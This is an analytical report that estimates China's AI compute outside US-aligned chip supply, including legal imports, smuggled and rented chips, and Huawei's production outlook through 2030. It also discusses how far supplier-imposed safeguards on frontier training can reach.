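# Frontier AI Training Outside US-Aligned Chip Supply: Its Likely Share and the Limits of Supplier-Imposed Safeguards

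## What counts as training outside US-aligned chip supply, and why does its share matter?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. Developers train them by running an enormous number of arithmetic operations over text and other data. Running a finished model to answer users' requests is a separate stage called inference. Both stages need data centres full of specialised chips, whose processing power is called "compute". US firms, above all Nvidia, design most of the world's AI chips, and companies in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands make them or provide the tools and parts. These companies follow US export rules. Their chips, and the cloud services that run on them, make up US-aligned chip supply.

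Most leading developers depend on US-aligned chip supply, which gives the suppliers leverage over them. The suppliers could refuse service to any developer that does not take minimum precautions against misuse, such as blocking help with biological weapons or guarding the model's files against theft. This threat works only on developers that cannot get compute elsewhere. China has capable AI developers, a domestic chip industry led by Huawei, and a large stock of imported chips, so an alternative exists. How much that alternative matters depends first on how much compute China has.

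### How an AI chip is made

The four leading US designers of AI chips, Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, leave manufacturing to foundries, which are factories that make chips to other firms' specifications. For leading AI chips, the foundry is almost always TSMC of Taiwan, which makes about 90 per cent of the world's most advanced chips, according to MacroPolo. TSMC uses light to print circuits onto a silicon wafer, layer by layer, then cuts the wafer into pieces called dies. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch firm ASML makes. Each machine costs more than $150 million and takes 18 months to build, according to MacroPolo.

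A processor die also needs fast memory beside it, or it sits idle waiting for data. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacked memory dies, and three companies make it: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. In the last step, packaging, TSMC places the processor and memory stacks side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring, because an ordinary circuit board cannot carry data between them fast enough. One Nvidia Blackwell chip joins two large processor dies with eight stacks of HBM.

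Several of these stages are supply chokepoints, where so few firms operate that they can refuse service or attach terms to it. The tightest chokepoint has changed over time. *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, shows that packaging was the main shortage in late 2024 and early 2025, when the four US designers took nearly all of TSMC's packaging capacity. Memory then became the main shortage, and Epoch expects it to remain so through 2027. Processor manufacturing was less of a constraint because the four designers used only about 11 per cent of the world's leading-edge capacity in 2024 and 2025, and could outbid phone and PC makers for more.

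China has its own firms at these stages, but their tools are weaker. Export controls keep EUV machines from SMIC, China's leading foundry. Epoch AI reports that SMIC's best process in mass production fits about 113 million transistors per square millimetre, compared with roughly 224 million for the TSMC process used to make Nvidia's new Rubin chips. Huawei designs its Ascend AI chips around what SMIC can make and around a shortage of HBM, which is currently the main limit on Huawei's output.

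### Conditions of service and the weakest link

A cloud provider is better placed than anyone else in the supply chain to impose a safeguard, because it keeps the machines and can immediately cut off a developer that breaks the terms. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes four roles for such providers: securing the infrastructure, keeping records of who uses how much, verifying what customers do, and enforcing rules by restricting access. It notes that governments already use airlines and banks to check identities and turn people away. Cloud providers could impose safeguards on some of the most important developers, since OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent it from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google (Epoch AI, *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, 2026).

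A chip seller has less control because the buyer takes the hardware away after the sale. The seller can write conditions into the contract, and a government can add its own through an export licence. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that licenses such exports, began reviewing case by case whether to allow exports to China of chips up to the level of Nvidia's H200. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that up to one million chips could be exported under that rule. Existing US export rules mainly govern who may have the chips, whereas a safeguard condition would use the leverage available at the time of sale to influence how a developer trains and releases its models.

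A single serious developer that does not need the service could defeat such a scheme. Heim and colleagues acknowledge this risk in their own proposal, writing that its success depends on enough countries adopting it to keep AI work from moving to places with less oversight. Since the early 1980s, economists have modelled situations like this as weakest-link public goods. Contributions to most public goods add up, so if nine factories out of ten filter their smoke, the air is much cleaner. But with a weakest-link good, the lowest contribution sets the level for everyone. The standard example is a dyke around an island, where each family maintains its own stretch and the sea comes in at the lowest point.

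Safeguards against misuse can fail if even one developer leaves them out. Suppose ten developers each have a model able to guide an amateur through making a dangerous pathogen, and only nine of the models refuse to help. Anyone with bad intentions will use the tenth, so the public is about as well protected as if none of them refused.

In theory, people shirk less on a weakest-link good than on an ordinary public good because nobody benefits from the others' extra effort. The natural outcome is that everyone contributes the same amount, but that amount can as easily be low as high. Once one developer stays out, the others' safeguards protect the public less, and each has a weaker reason to maintain them. The prediction of less shirking also assumes that everyone values the good enough to contribute, which may not be true of a developer in commercial or national competition.

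Comparing safeguards to a dyke overstates the danger of a single gap in two respects. A model without safeguards does harm only if it is capable enough to help people who would misuse it and those people can get access to it. And if nine of ten models have safeguards, those safeguards still stop people who are careless or impulsive, or who never learn that the tenth exists. The danger therefore depends partly on the size of the gap, so it is worth estimating how much compute is not subject to suppliers' conditions.

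### Which compute a supplier can still condition

The nationality of the chip's designer is a poor guide to this, because two identical Nvidia processors are at opposite ends of the scale if one is in a rented rack and the other is in a smuggler's warehouse.

| Source of compute | Can a US-aligned supplier attach conditions? | Leverage that remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent abroad | Fully, while the rental lasts | The provider can end access |
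| Chips ordered but not yet delivered | Yes, at the point of sale | Little once the chips arrive |
| Imported chips already delivered | Hardly | Technical support, spare parts, the hope of future orders |
| Smuggled chips | No | None |
| Chinese-made chips | No | None over their use; controls on tools and memory can limit their number |

The last three rows form the outside pool, or unconditioned compute.

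The first row is the least intuitive, because Chinese firms rent a good deal of compute in Southeast Asia and elsewhere, yet not all of it is outside US control. Under a November 2026 rule, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if it knows that the centre will provide more than a set amount of computing to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). BIS (2026) presented the rule as a way to stop companies from getting round chip export limits by renting the same chips in third countries.

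The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 performs about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives it a score of about 16,000, so the threshold is roughly 750 H100s. Frontier training takes tens of thousands of chips, so any rental of that size far exceeds the threshold. The rule also covers chips exported from the United States for a permitted use if their owner later turns them over to such customers. Data centres that already served Chinese firms above the threshold got 90 days to obtain a licence or face restrictions on future exports.

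As that last threat suggests, a supplier's only real leverage over hardware it has already delivered is the owner's wish to buy more. This leverage is strong when the owner is growing. Epoch estimates that OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025, so the chips it had at the start of each year provided only about a quarter of the compute it was using by the end. The leverage also applies to developers such as Google that own their chips, because they don't have to rent from a cloud provider but still need new chips from TSMC. A Chinese buyer that US rules already shut out of most new chips has much less to lose.

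Beyond that, there is little control over a chip after delivery. US export rules depend on knowing who uses a chip after the sale but, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) observes, provide no way to find out. *5G CATS* (2026), a proposal for tracking chips by mobile network, gives a recent example. On 1 October 2026, US authorities arrested the owner of a Californian server business, who is accused of sending more than $300 million of Nvidia-based servers to China through Malaysia and Singapore on false paperwork. In this and similar cases, investigators reconstructed the route from shipping and payment records months or years later. Engineers have proposed chips that need a periodic licence to keep running, or that a supplier could switch off remotely. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) reports that these enforcement mechanisms remain largely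 policy proposals, still some way from buildable designs. If Nvidia shipped such chips, the third row of the table would change for future deliveries but not for chips already in China.

Training counts as "outside" here if US-aligned suppliers could not set conditions on it. It may still be subject to other safeguards. Heim and colleagues list China among the jurisdictions trying to impose reporting requirements on AI firms and compute providers, and a developer using Huawei hardware may filter dangerous requests because its government, customers or staff want it to.

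### Measuring compute: the H100-equivalent

To add up chips of very different strength, analysts convert them to a common unit, usually the H100-equivalent (H100e), named after the Nvidia chip that was most widely used in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* calculates H100e by dividing a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiplying the result by the number of chips.

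Nvidia's H20 makes a good worked example. Nvidia built this chip for China after the United States tightened its limits on arithmetic speed in October 2023. An H20 performs just under 0.15 times as many operations a second as an H100. Chinese customers bought about 1,495,000 of them before sales stopped in April 2025, by the estimate in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an attempt by a newsletter on Chinese technology to count the country's chips source by source. The conversion gives

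1,495,000 × 0.15 ≈ 224,000 H100e.

So a million and a half H20s count as fewer than a quarter of a million H100s. Yet Nvidia gave the H20 unusually high memory bandwidth, the rate at which data moves between memory and processor, and ChinaTalk judges it arguably better than the H100 at inference, when a model produces its answers. For each new piece of text, the processor must fetch the model's stored numbers from memory and do only a little arithmetic on each, so it spends much of its time waiting for data. An H20 has slightly more bandwidth than an H100, so measured by bandwidth, the same shipment would count as more than 1.5 million H100s, about seven times the first figure.

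How far older chips lag behind newer ones depends on the measure. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) calculate in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* that the 16-bit arithmetic speed of Nvidia's data-centre chips doubled every 1.43 years between the mid-2000s and 2025, while memory bandwidth took more than three years to double. At those rates, five years of progress multiplies arithmetic speed by about eleven and bandwidth by about three. A country that is several years behind therefore looks much further behind in H100e than in bandwidth. In Epoch's projection for 2028, if Huawei has only Chinese-made HBM, its output is roughly 1 per cent of Nvidia's by arithmetic and 3.2 per cent by bandwidth.

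Counting chips in H100e can also overstate the weaker side's capacity. Training a large model means splitting the work over thousands of chips that must keep exchanging results, and data moves between chips far more slowly than within them. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* reports that in a group of eight Nvidia B200s, memory supplies 64 terabytes a second in total, while the links between the chips supply 14.4. The article imagines two countries with 2 million H100e each. One has 1.55 million chips, with its best ones packed into a few purpose-built centres. The other has about 7 million, mostly weak and scattered. The first would be better placed to train a frontier model, though the article goes too far in concluding that only the first could do so, since good networking and software can recover part of the loss. For inference, H100e probably understates the capacity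 of a pool rich in H20s. For training, it probably overstates the capacity of a pool of Chinese-made chips, whose software is also less mature. H100e is still the most useful single unit here because this report is concerned with training, which depends more on arithmetic than inference does.

### Four quantities that are easy to confuse

Claims about "China's share of compute" can differ several-fold without contradicting one another, because they refer to different things.

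Annual production is the compute a chipmaker produces in one year. Epoch expects Huawei to make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, and Nvidia to ship 5.9 million chips, equivalent to 23 million H100s. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) puts Nvidia's output at roughly 25 times Huawei's. On this measure, the pool of compute outside US-aligned supply looks negligible.

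The installed base is all the AI chips in use at a given date, regardless of maker or age. Analysts estimate it from cumulative deliveries, which include some chips still waiting for a data centre and some that have worn out. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world total above 15 million H100e in January 2026. Nvidia's output for 2026 alone is larger than the entire stock at the start of that year. Older chips therefore quickly become a smaller part of the total, and a pool that is now a sizeable share of the installed base will lose share unless its owners expand it about as fast as the total grows.

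Compute accessible to Chinese firms is a third quantity, broader than the outside pool. ChinaTalk estimates it at 2.8 million H100e, with a range from 1.8 to 4.8 million. That is 14 per cent of a world total that had by then reached about 20 million, a far larger share than one would infer from Huawei's production. But Chinese firms rent about 1 million of the 2.8 million abroad, and a US-aligned supplier can still attach conditions to that compute. Without that rented compute, the outside pool is nearer 1.8 million, or 9 per cent. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 study of US technology controls, divides the installed base in the United States by the total compute available to Chinese firms. This ratio is a sensible measure of national advantage but is less suited to judging supplier conditions, because it counts rented American chips on the Chinese side.

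Safeguards on training would govern only the fourth quantity, compute spent on frontier training, which is much smaller than the others. Epoch's central estimates add up to about 6.1 million H100e used by five leading US developers at the end of 2025. OpenAI had the most, with 1.74 million. Roughly half of its compute that year went to research and training, and the rest served its users. In 2024, most of OpenAI's research compute went to experiments rather than final training runs. If that pattern held in 2025, the final runs used less than a quarter of OpenAI's compute, or under 440,000 H100e.

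An outside pool of 1.8 million H100e is less than a tenth of the world's compute, but it is several times what a frontier training run needs. However, the pool is split among many rival firms, which use much of it to serve customers, and it contains different kinds of chips that do not work well together. The amount one developer could use to train a single model therefore matters more than the total.

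## How much AI compute do Chinese developers have, and from which sources?

No government or company publishes a full count of the AI chips that Chinese firms can use, so analysts estimate totals from sales records, court cases, news reports and guesses about demand. Their estimates imply an outside pool of about 1.8 million H100e in early 2026 and about 3.5 million by the end of the year. Company accounts record legal imports fairly well, but hardly anyone knows how much compute Chinese firms rent.

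### Counting the chips

The most detailed public count is the one that ChinaTalk made in spring 2026, which adds up four sources.

| Source | Central estimate (H100e) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 463,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Rented chips | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
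| Total | 2,845,000 | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

The figures for legal imports and Chinese-made chips come mostly from company reports and Epoch AI's sales data. ChinaTalk estimated rentals, and smuggling in 2025, by running simulations that drew each unknown at random from a plausible range many thousands of times and recorded the spread of results.

The low and high ends of the range for the total are almost exactly the sums of the four low figures and the four high figures. The true total would be at either end only if all four estimates were badly off in the same direction. If their errors are independent, a range of about 2.2 to 4.1 million would carry the same confidence. ChinaTalk, however, trusts the total only to within a factor of ten. Adding the low and high figures without the rented chips puts the outside pool between 1.1 and 3.0 million.

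Huawei supplied more than three-quarters of the Chinese-made compute, with about 600,000 of its older Ascend 910B chips and 650,000 of its 910C chips. Nine smaller makers, led by Alibaba's chip unit T-Head, supplied the rest, equivalent to 204,000 Nvidia H100 chips. These figures are based on the makers' rated speeds, and ChinaTalk warns that independent testers have not yet established how much of that speed Huawei's chips and software deliver.

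The chips that Chinese firms can legally import have changed with US export rules. Until October 2022, they could buy Nvidia's A100. The United States then restricted chips that combined fast arithmetic with fast links to other chips, and Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which kept the arithmetic speed but had slower links. A year later the United States restricted those two as well, and Nvidia replaced them with the H20.

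| Nvidia chip | Legal sales ended | Chips sold to China | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | October 2022 | 198,000 | 62,000 |
| A800 | October 2023 | 121,000 | 38,000 |
| H800 | October 2023 | 116,000 | 116,000 |
| H20 | April 2025 | 1,495,000 | 224,000 |

AMD's chips add the equivalent of about 22,000 H100s. H20s make up three-quarters of the imported chips but provide less than half of the computing power. There are far fewer H800s, but they matter more for training. The Chinese developer DeepSeek used them to train its V3 model.

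Legal imports have hardly grown since. The US government eased its restrictions in December 2025 by allowing sales of the H200, which matches the H100 in arithmetic speed. But *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) estimates that only about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China by November 2026, though the January rule could have allowed one million. Chinese buyers now avoid US chips even where licences exist, according to *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030* (Hart, 2026).

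### Counting the work the chips do

A second writer at ChinaTalk, who had not seen the first count, estimated how much computing China's AI services need and also got about 2.8 million H100e.

ChinaTalk's calculation starts with inference. It estimates that serving every chatbot, business customer, recommendation feed and surveillance system would take 237,000 H100e running constantly. Business use is the largest item, at about 50,000 H100e, assuming it is 40 per cent of the American level. The 300 million people who send only occasional queries account for about 1,000. Inference chips are idle much of the time, so the estimate rises to 431,000 H100e at an assumed 55 per cent utilisation.

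Training adds about 298 million H100e-hours a year. A training chip that runs for four months of the year at 80 per cent utilisation supplies 2,336 hours, so training takes another 128,000 H100e. Together the two come to roughly 558,000. The last step assumes that only 20 per cent of all the chips China has acquired are at work at any moment:

558,000 ÷ 0.20 ≈ 2.8 million H100e.

ChinaTalk takes the match between its two totals as a hint that they are roughly right, but the match is weak evidence. The last step multiplies the earlier result by five, based on a 20 per cent figure that comes from conversations and commonly quoted ranges. The total would be 1.9 million at 30 per cent and 5.6 million at 10 per cent, a range wide enough to include almost any plausible count of chips.

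The last step also seems to count idle time twice. The 558,000 figure already includes inference chips waiting for requests and training chips unused for eight months of the year. On average, only about 237,000 H100e are running inference and 34,000 are running training. If together these are 20 per cent of the fleet, the fleet is about 1.4 million H100e, half the published total.

If the 20 per cent means the share of chips in service, with the rest in transit, awaiting installation or held in reserve, it is probably too low. It would leave 2.2 million H100e out of service. That is more than Chinese firms own in ChinaTalk's other count, so they would also have to be renting some 400,000 H100e that they were not using. Firms that buy smuggled chips and rent more from foreign companies are unlikely to leave so many idle.

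The workload figures could be too low, and that opposite error may hide this one. The training estimate starts from the 2.8 million chip-hours that DeepSeek disclosed for V3, a model from December 2024, and adds 50% for under-reporting. ChinaTalk's writer is least confident in the allowance of 45,000 H100e for surveillance, military and industrial uses.

The workload count is more useful as a rough minimum, since China could hardly run its publicly visible services on much less than half a million H100e. It also suggests that training uses a small part of the total. The estimate's 128,000 H100e for training cover about twenty organisations, including five large technology companies, as well as work on video models and self-driving cars.

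### Why one estimate is 5 per cent and another is an eighth

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Chinese companies' share of the world's AI compute at just over 5 per cent at the end of 2025. Google alone owned about a quarter, or 5 million H100 equivalents. ChinaTalk, using a world total also from Epoch, estimates that China has access to about an eighth of the world's AI compute.

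Most of the difference comes from which chips each estimate includes. Epoch counts the Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips that customers in mainland China bought legally. In ChinaTalk's data, those chips come to 1.16 million H100e, or 5.8 per cent of a world total of 20 million. Adding chips from smaller Chinese makers raises the share to 6.8 per cent, adding smuggled chips raises it to 9.1 per cent, and adding rented chips raises it to 14.2 per cent, or about a seventh. The outside pool includes the smuggled chips but not the rented ones, so its share is 9.1 per cent.

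The two sources agree on the legally bought chips partly because ChinaTalk took its Nvidia, AMD and Huawei numbers from Epoch. They estimated smuggling separately, which allows a partial check. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100e smuggled through 2025, about a third of China's total. That implies a total just under 2 million before rentals, close to ChinaTalk's 1.8 million.

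Epoch also finds that China's share of owned compute has fallen, even as Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the country's main source of new compute.

### Official exaflops and units shipped

Chinese officials publish compute totals in exaflops, or billions of billions of operations a second. A reader's comment on ChinaTalk's article cites a government speech that put the country's AI compute at 1,590 exaflops at the end of 2025. The industry ministry wants 9,800 exaflops by 2030, according to Hart.

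Converting these totals into H100e requires knowing how many bits each operation handles, which the headline figures omit. The H100 performs 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, or half as many 16-bit ones. The total for 2025 is therefore about 0.8 million H100e if officials counted 8-bit operations and 1.6 million if they counted 16-bit ones. The target for 2030 would be 4.9 million or 9.8 million, respectively.

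At 16-bit precision, the 2025 total is close to the 1.8 million H100e that ChinaTalk estimates are in China. The two figures may cover different chips, so their closeness does not confirm either one. The official total may omit smuggled Nvidia servers, whose owners have good reason not to report them, and may include older or weaker hardware that ChinaTalk did not count.

Market researchers such as IDC count chips shipped, which gives a weak chip the same weight as a strong one. About one million Nvidia chips reached China legally in 2024, while Huawei reportedly made 200,000 of its 910B, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. Nvidia therefore led by five to one in units. If nearly all the Nvidia chips were H20s, its lead in computing power was little more than two to one, or about 150,000 H100e against 67,000. Shipment figures also cover a single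 year, so comparing them with an installed base requires adding up several years and subtracting chips that have worn out.

### How much do Chinese firms rent?

Rented compute is the largest of ChinaTalk's four sources and the least certain. ChinaTalk starts with clusters identified by reporters or company documents, such as the one Oracle and ByteDance (TikTok's parent company) have in Johor, Malaysia. It then adds ranges for data centres in America, Europe and other parts of Asia, and applies a multiplier to account for undiscovered rentals. ChinaTalk asked the four major American cloud providers what share of their compute serves firms based in China, and none would say. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that a US government agency was still mapping these rentals in August 2026.

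Another analysis, *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, gives only a lower bound of 670,000 H100e and an upper bound of about 9 million. The upper bound is so high because outsiders can rule out little from ownership data alone. US-headquartered cloud providers account for about 16 million of the 20 million H100e sold since 2022, and American AI labs rent only part of that.

Prices make a figure near the upper bound very unlikely. In December 2025, the Chinese internet company Tencent signed a $1.2 billion contract to use 15,000 Nvidia B200 chips through a Japanese cloud company, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). A B200 has about 2.5 times the arithmetic speed of an H100, so Tencent agreed to pay about $32,000 per H100e. At that price, 9 million H100e would cost nearly $290 billion, more than half of the $532 billion that Hart gives as China's planned investment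 in AI computing over five years. ChinaTalk's estimate of about 1 million H100e would cost $33 billion, which is a much more believable sum for a handful of very large companies.

Chips rented abroad are part of China's capacity for frontier training. Alibaba and ByteDance have both used Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia to train their latest language models, as the Carnegie Endowment notes. ChinaTalk doubts that rented chips are useful for frontier training, because signals take too long to travel between China and a foreign data centre. That delay should matter little, since the heavy traffic in training runs between chips at the same site, while the developer sends instructions and collects results. Chinese limits on sending users' data abroad may be a bigger obstacle.

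Rented and smuggled chips are not always easy to tell apart. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, bought at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and late 2025, officially to rent them out from Southeast Asia to Alibaba and others. According to Grunewald, Nvidia audited the company and could not find about 50,000 of them. Nvidia later said it had located substantially all the chips, and Megaspeed denies smuggling any. If the 50,000 had gone to China, the country's total would have stayed the same, but the chips would have moved into the outside pool.

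### Growth in 2026 and 2027

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, produced a newer estimate in October 2026. The Korean journalist 정 (2026) reports its main figures in *中 AI 연산력 46% 엔비디아 칩 의존"...통제 시 큰 타격 예상*. IFP expects Chinese AI firms to have 4.6 million H100e at the end of 2026 and 8.8 million at the end of 2027, if the trend before November's US rule on renting continues. About 24 per cent of their compute is rented and about 22 per cent is smuggled. Rented compute would grow from 1.0 million to 2.8 million H100e.

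Subtracting the rented part gives an estimate of the outside pool, although these results are not IFP's own:

- end of 2026: 4.6 million − 1.1 million (24 per cent) = 3.5 million H100e
- end of 2027: 8.8 million − 2.8 million = 6.0 million H100e

The 2026 figure fits the other evidence fairly well. Smuggled chips, at 22 per cent, come to about 1.0 million H100e. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) say in *No Red Flags* that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts ended up in China. At a rule-of-thumb 1.4 kilowatts per H100, including cooling and networking, that is about 1.1 million H100s. The remaining 2.5 million H100e must be legal imports and Chinese-made chips. ChinaTalk put these at 1.4 million in the spring, and Epoch expects Huawei to add 0.9 million during 2026. Smaller Chinese makers and the few licensed H200s could supply most of the rest.

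ChinaTalk's workload method does much worse as a forecast. Assuming inference demand grows fivefold in a year, roughly the recent global rate, the method gives about 11 million H100e for the end of 2026, more than twice IFP's figure. Either each chip now handles far more requests or much of the demand has gone unmet, and either way a fixed utilisation rate is a poor basis for projecting China's stock of chips.

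The outside pool has roughly doubled in 2026, but so has the world's stock. Nvidia's expected output for the year, 23 million H100e, would alone raise the world total from 20 million to 43 million. The outside pool would then be about 8 per cent of the total, and less after adding chips made by Google, Amazon and others.

If the United States does not enforce its controls robustly, Rhodium Group expects it to have six to seven times as much compute as Chinese firms in 2027. Multiplying IFP's 8.8 million H100e by that ratio implies 53 to 62 million H100e in the United States, which is plausible given how fast Nvidia is shipping chips. The American lead is wider in training compute, at about 16 times, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian summary of press coverage of the IFP report. This wider lead would fit ChinaTalk's estimate that training takes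 less than a quarter of the compute in service in China. At OpenAI, research and training take about half.

IFP's projection for 2027 depends heavily on imports. ServerNews reports that about 65 per cent of the compute would run on US-designed chips, which is 5.7 million H100e. If all the rented chips are US-designed, 2.9 million of that would be inside China, alongside 3.1 million H100e of Chinese-made chips. Imported chips inside China come to about 1.5 million H100e at the end of 2026 (1.0 million smuggled and 0.5 million legal), so they would have to nearly double in a year. Licensed sales would have to rise far above the roughly 40,000 H200s delivered so far to supply that increase. Otherwise, smugglers would have to bring in more during 2027 than in all earlier years combined. If imports stopped altogether, the outside pool would still reach about 4.6 million H100e by the end of 2027,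 and two-thirds of it would be Chinese-made.

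## How many AI chips can China make for itself through 2030?

Chinese companies are on course to make AI chips equivalent to about 1.1 million Nvidia H100s (H100e) in 2026, with about four-fifths of that coming from Huawei. More than 40 per cent of Huawei's output depends on foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM), mostly from a stockpile that is about to run out. Using only Chinese-made HBM, Huawei could make about 1 million H100e a year by 2028. An optimistic case for 2030 is 12 to 18 million H100e, but that would require a huge expansion of Chinese memory plants and a doubling in the speed of Huawei's chips with every yearly generation.

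### Epoch AI's model of Huawei

Huawei can get processor dies more easily than it can get memory, so Epoch AI starts its estimate with the silicon wafers that Chinese companies turn into high-bandwidth memory (HBM). ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), China's largest memory maker, was starting about 5,000 HBM wafers a month at the end of 2025. Epoch uses forecasts from the research firm SemiAnalysis that the rate will reach 30,000 by the end of 2026, 55,000 by the end of 2027 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. Epoch assumes XMC, a smaller Chinese company, makes a tenth as much HBM as CXMT.

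CXMT reaches each of those rates only in December, and a wafer takes about five months to become part of a finished chip. Wafers that CXMT starts in the autumn of 2026 therefore end up in chips in 2027. Allowing for both delays cuts the 2026 estimate by three-quarters, to the equivalent of about 90,000 CXMT wafers for the year.

Output also depends on yield, the share of products that work. Epoch's results imply that each wafer produces about 12 usable stacks of HBM, or roughly 100 good memory dies at eight per stack. A wafer has room for several hundred dies, so the estimate already allows for heavy losses.

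Huawei then gets 75 per cent of CXMT's HBM in 2026, falling to 65 per cent in 2028 as other Chinese chip designers compete for it, plus everything XMC makes. That comes to about 960,000 stacks in 2026. The chip that uses them, the Ascend 950DT, takes four stacks of 24 gigabytes (GB) each:

960,000 ÷ 4 = 240,000 chips.

Each 950DT performs about 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, half as many as an H100, so the 240,000 chips equal about 120,000 H100e.

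Huawei will make far more chips than that in 2026, because it also has other kinds of memory. Applying the same conversion to each of Epoch's unit counts gives this breakdown:

| Chip | Memory | Units in 2026 | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |
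| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled and smuggled HBM | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| Total | | 1,500,000 | 880,000 |

The total of 1.5 million chips matches what Huawei expects to ship, according to the *Wall Street Journal*. Nvidia makes only about four times as many chips, but they provide 23 million H100e for the year. Huawei's chips provide less than 4 per cent as much compute, and no more than 6 per cent even at the end of Epoch's range most favourable to Huawei.

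Half of Huawei's chips for the year are 950PRs, which have no HBM. They probably use something close to LPDDR, the cheaper and slower memory found in phones. A 950PR moves 1.6 terabytes a second between memory and processor, compared with 4 for the 950DT. Huawei designed the 950PR for prefill, the stage of inference in which a model reads the user's request. Prefill requires a lot of arithmetic for each byte moved, so slow memory reduces performance less there than when the model writes its answer.

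The two kinds of Chinese memory together account for about 500,000 of the 880,000 H100e, and the other 380,000 depend on foreign HBM. As the stockpile of foreign HBM runs out, Chinese HBM has to replace it before Huawei's output can grow.

Replacing foreign memory will probably take most of 2027. Allowing for the same delays, Huawei's supply of HBM wafers next year is about four times this year's, enough for 400,000 to 500,000 H100e if yields stay the same. That is about 300,000 to 400,000 H100e more than this year, roughly what Huawei loses if it gets no more foreign memory. IFP's figures also imply flat output, with China adding about 1.1 million H100e of domestically made chips in both 2026 and 2027.

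### Why Nvidia stays so far ahead

By 2028, Chinese HBM would support just under 1 million H100e of Huawei chips a year, eight times as much as in 2026. Nvidia's output would grow about fourfold, to nearly 100 million H100e. Huawei's output would grow faster, but would still be only about 1 per cent of Nvidia's.

Epoch splits the compute gap between companies into two parts, the gap in usable HBM and the gap in compute per gigabyte of HBM. Multiplying the two gives the total gap. The same method works for memory bandwidth.

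| Nvidia's lead over Huawei, counting only Chinese HBM | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Compute per gigabyte | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| Total compute produced | About 200 times | About 100 times |
| Bandwidth per gigabyte | 0.96 times | 2.9 times |
| Total bandwidth produced | 71 times | 32 times |

In 2026, Huawei's main problem is a lack of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). By 2028, the weakness of its processors matters nearly as much. Even if Huawei had as much HBM as Nvidia that year, it would produce only a ninth as much compute.

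Measured by memory bandwidth, where being several years behind matters less, Huawei's output from Chinese HBM rises from 1.4 per cent of Nvidia's in 2026 to 3.2 per cent in 2028. The two companies' chips may offer the same bandwidth per dollar. Nvidia's B300 has twice the bandwidth of Huawei's 950DT, and Epoch assumes prices of about $40,000 and $20,000 respectively. But the B300 provides 3.4 times as much 4-bit arithmetic per dollar, so Huawei's chips are more competitive for serving models than for training them.

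The 2028 percentages depend on how much memory Nvidia puts on each chip, as well as on Huawei's output. Epoch assumes that Nvidia's next flagship, the Rubin Ultra, will have 256 GB. Early reports put the figure at about 1,000 GB, but Nvidia is considering much less because memory is scarce and expensive. At 1,000 GB per chip, the same supply of HBM would be enough for only a quarter as many chips, so Huawei's share would be higher without any increase in its own output.

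### Can CXMT make HBM in volume?

Recent reports suggest that CXMT is behind the schedule in Epoch's model. *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (Reuters, 2026) reports, citing two people familiar with the company's plans, that in late October CXMT expected to start limited production of HBM3E within two months. HBM3E is the generation that now brings in most of the industry's HBM revenue. Only 20 to 30 per cent of CXMT's HBM3E chips met specifications, compared with about 70 per cent at SK Hynix. In tests, CXMT's product performed more like SK Hynix's previous generation.

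A month later, *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (Downing, 2026) reported that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume. If so, many of the 240,000 chips that Epoch expected to contain Chinese HBM in 2026 will arrive late. Without any of them, Huawei's output for the year would fall from 880,000 to 760,000 H100e. But Huawei is shipping HBM under its own name and has not said who makes it. The memory could come from a Chinese plant that outsiders have missed, or from abroad.

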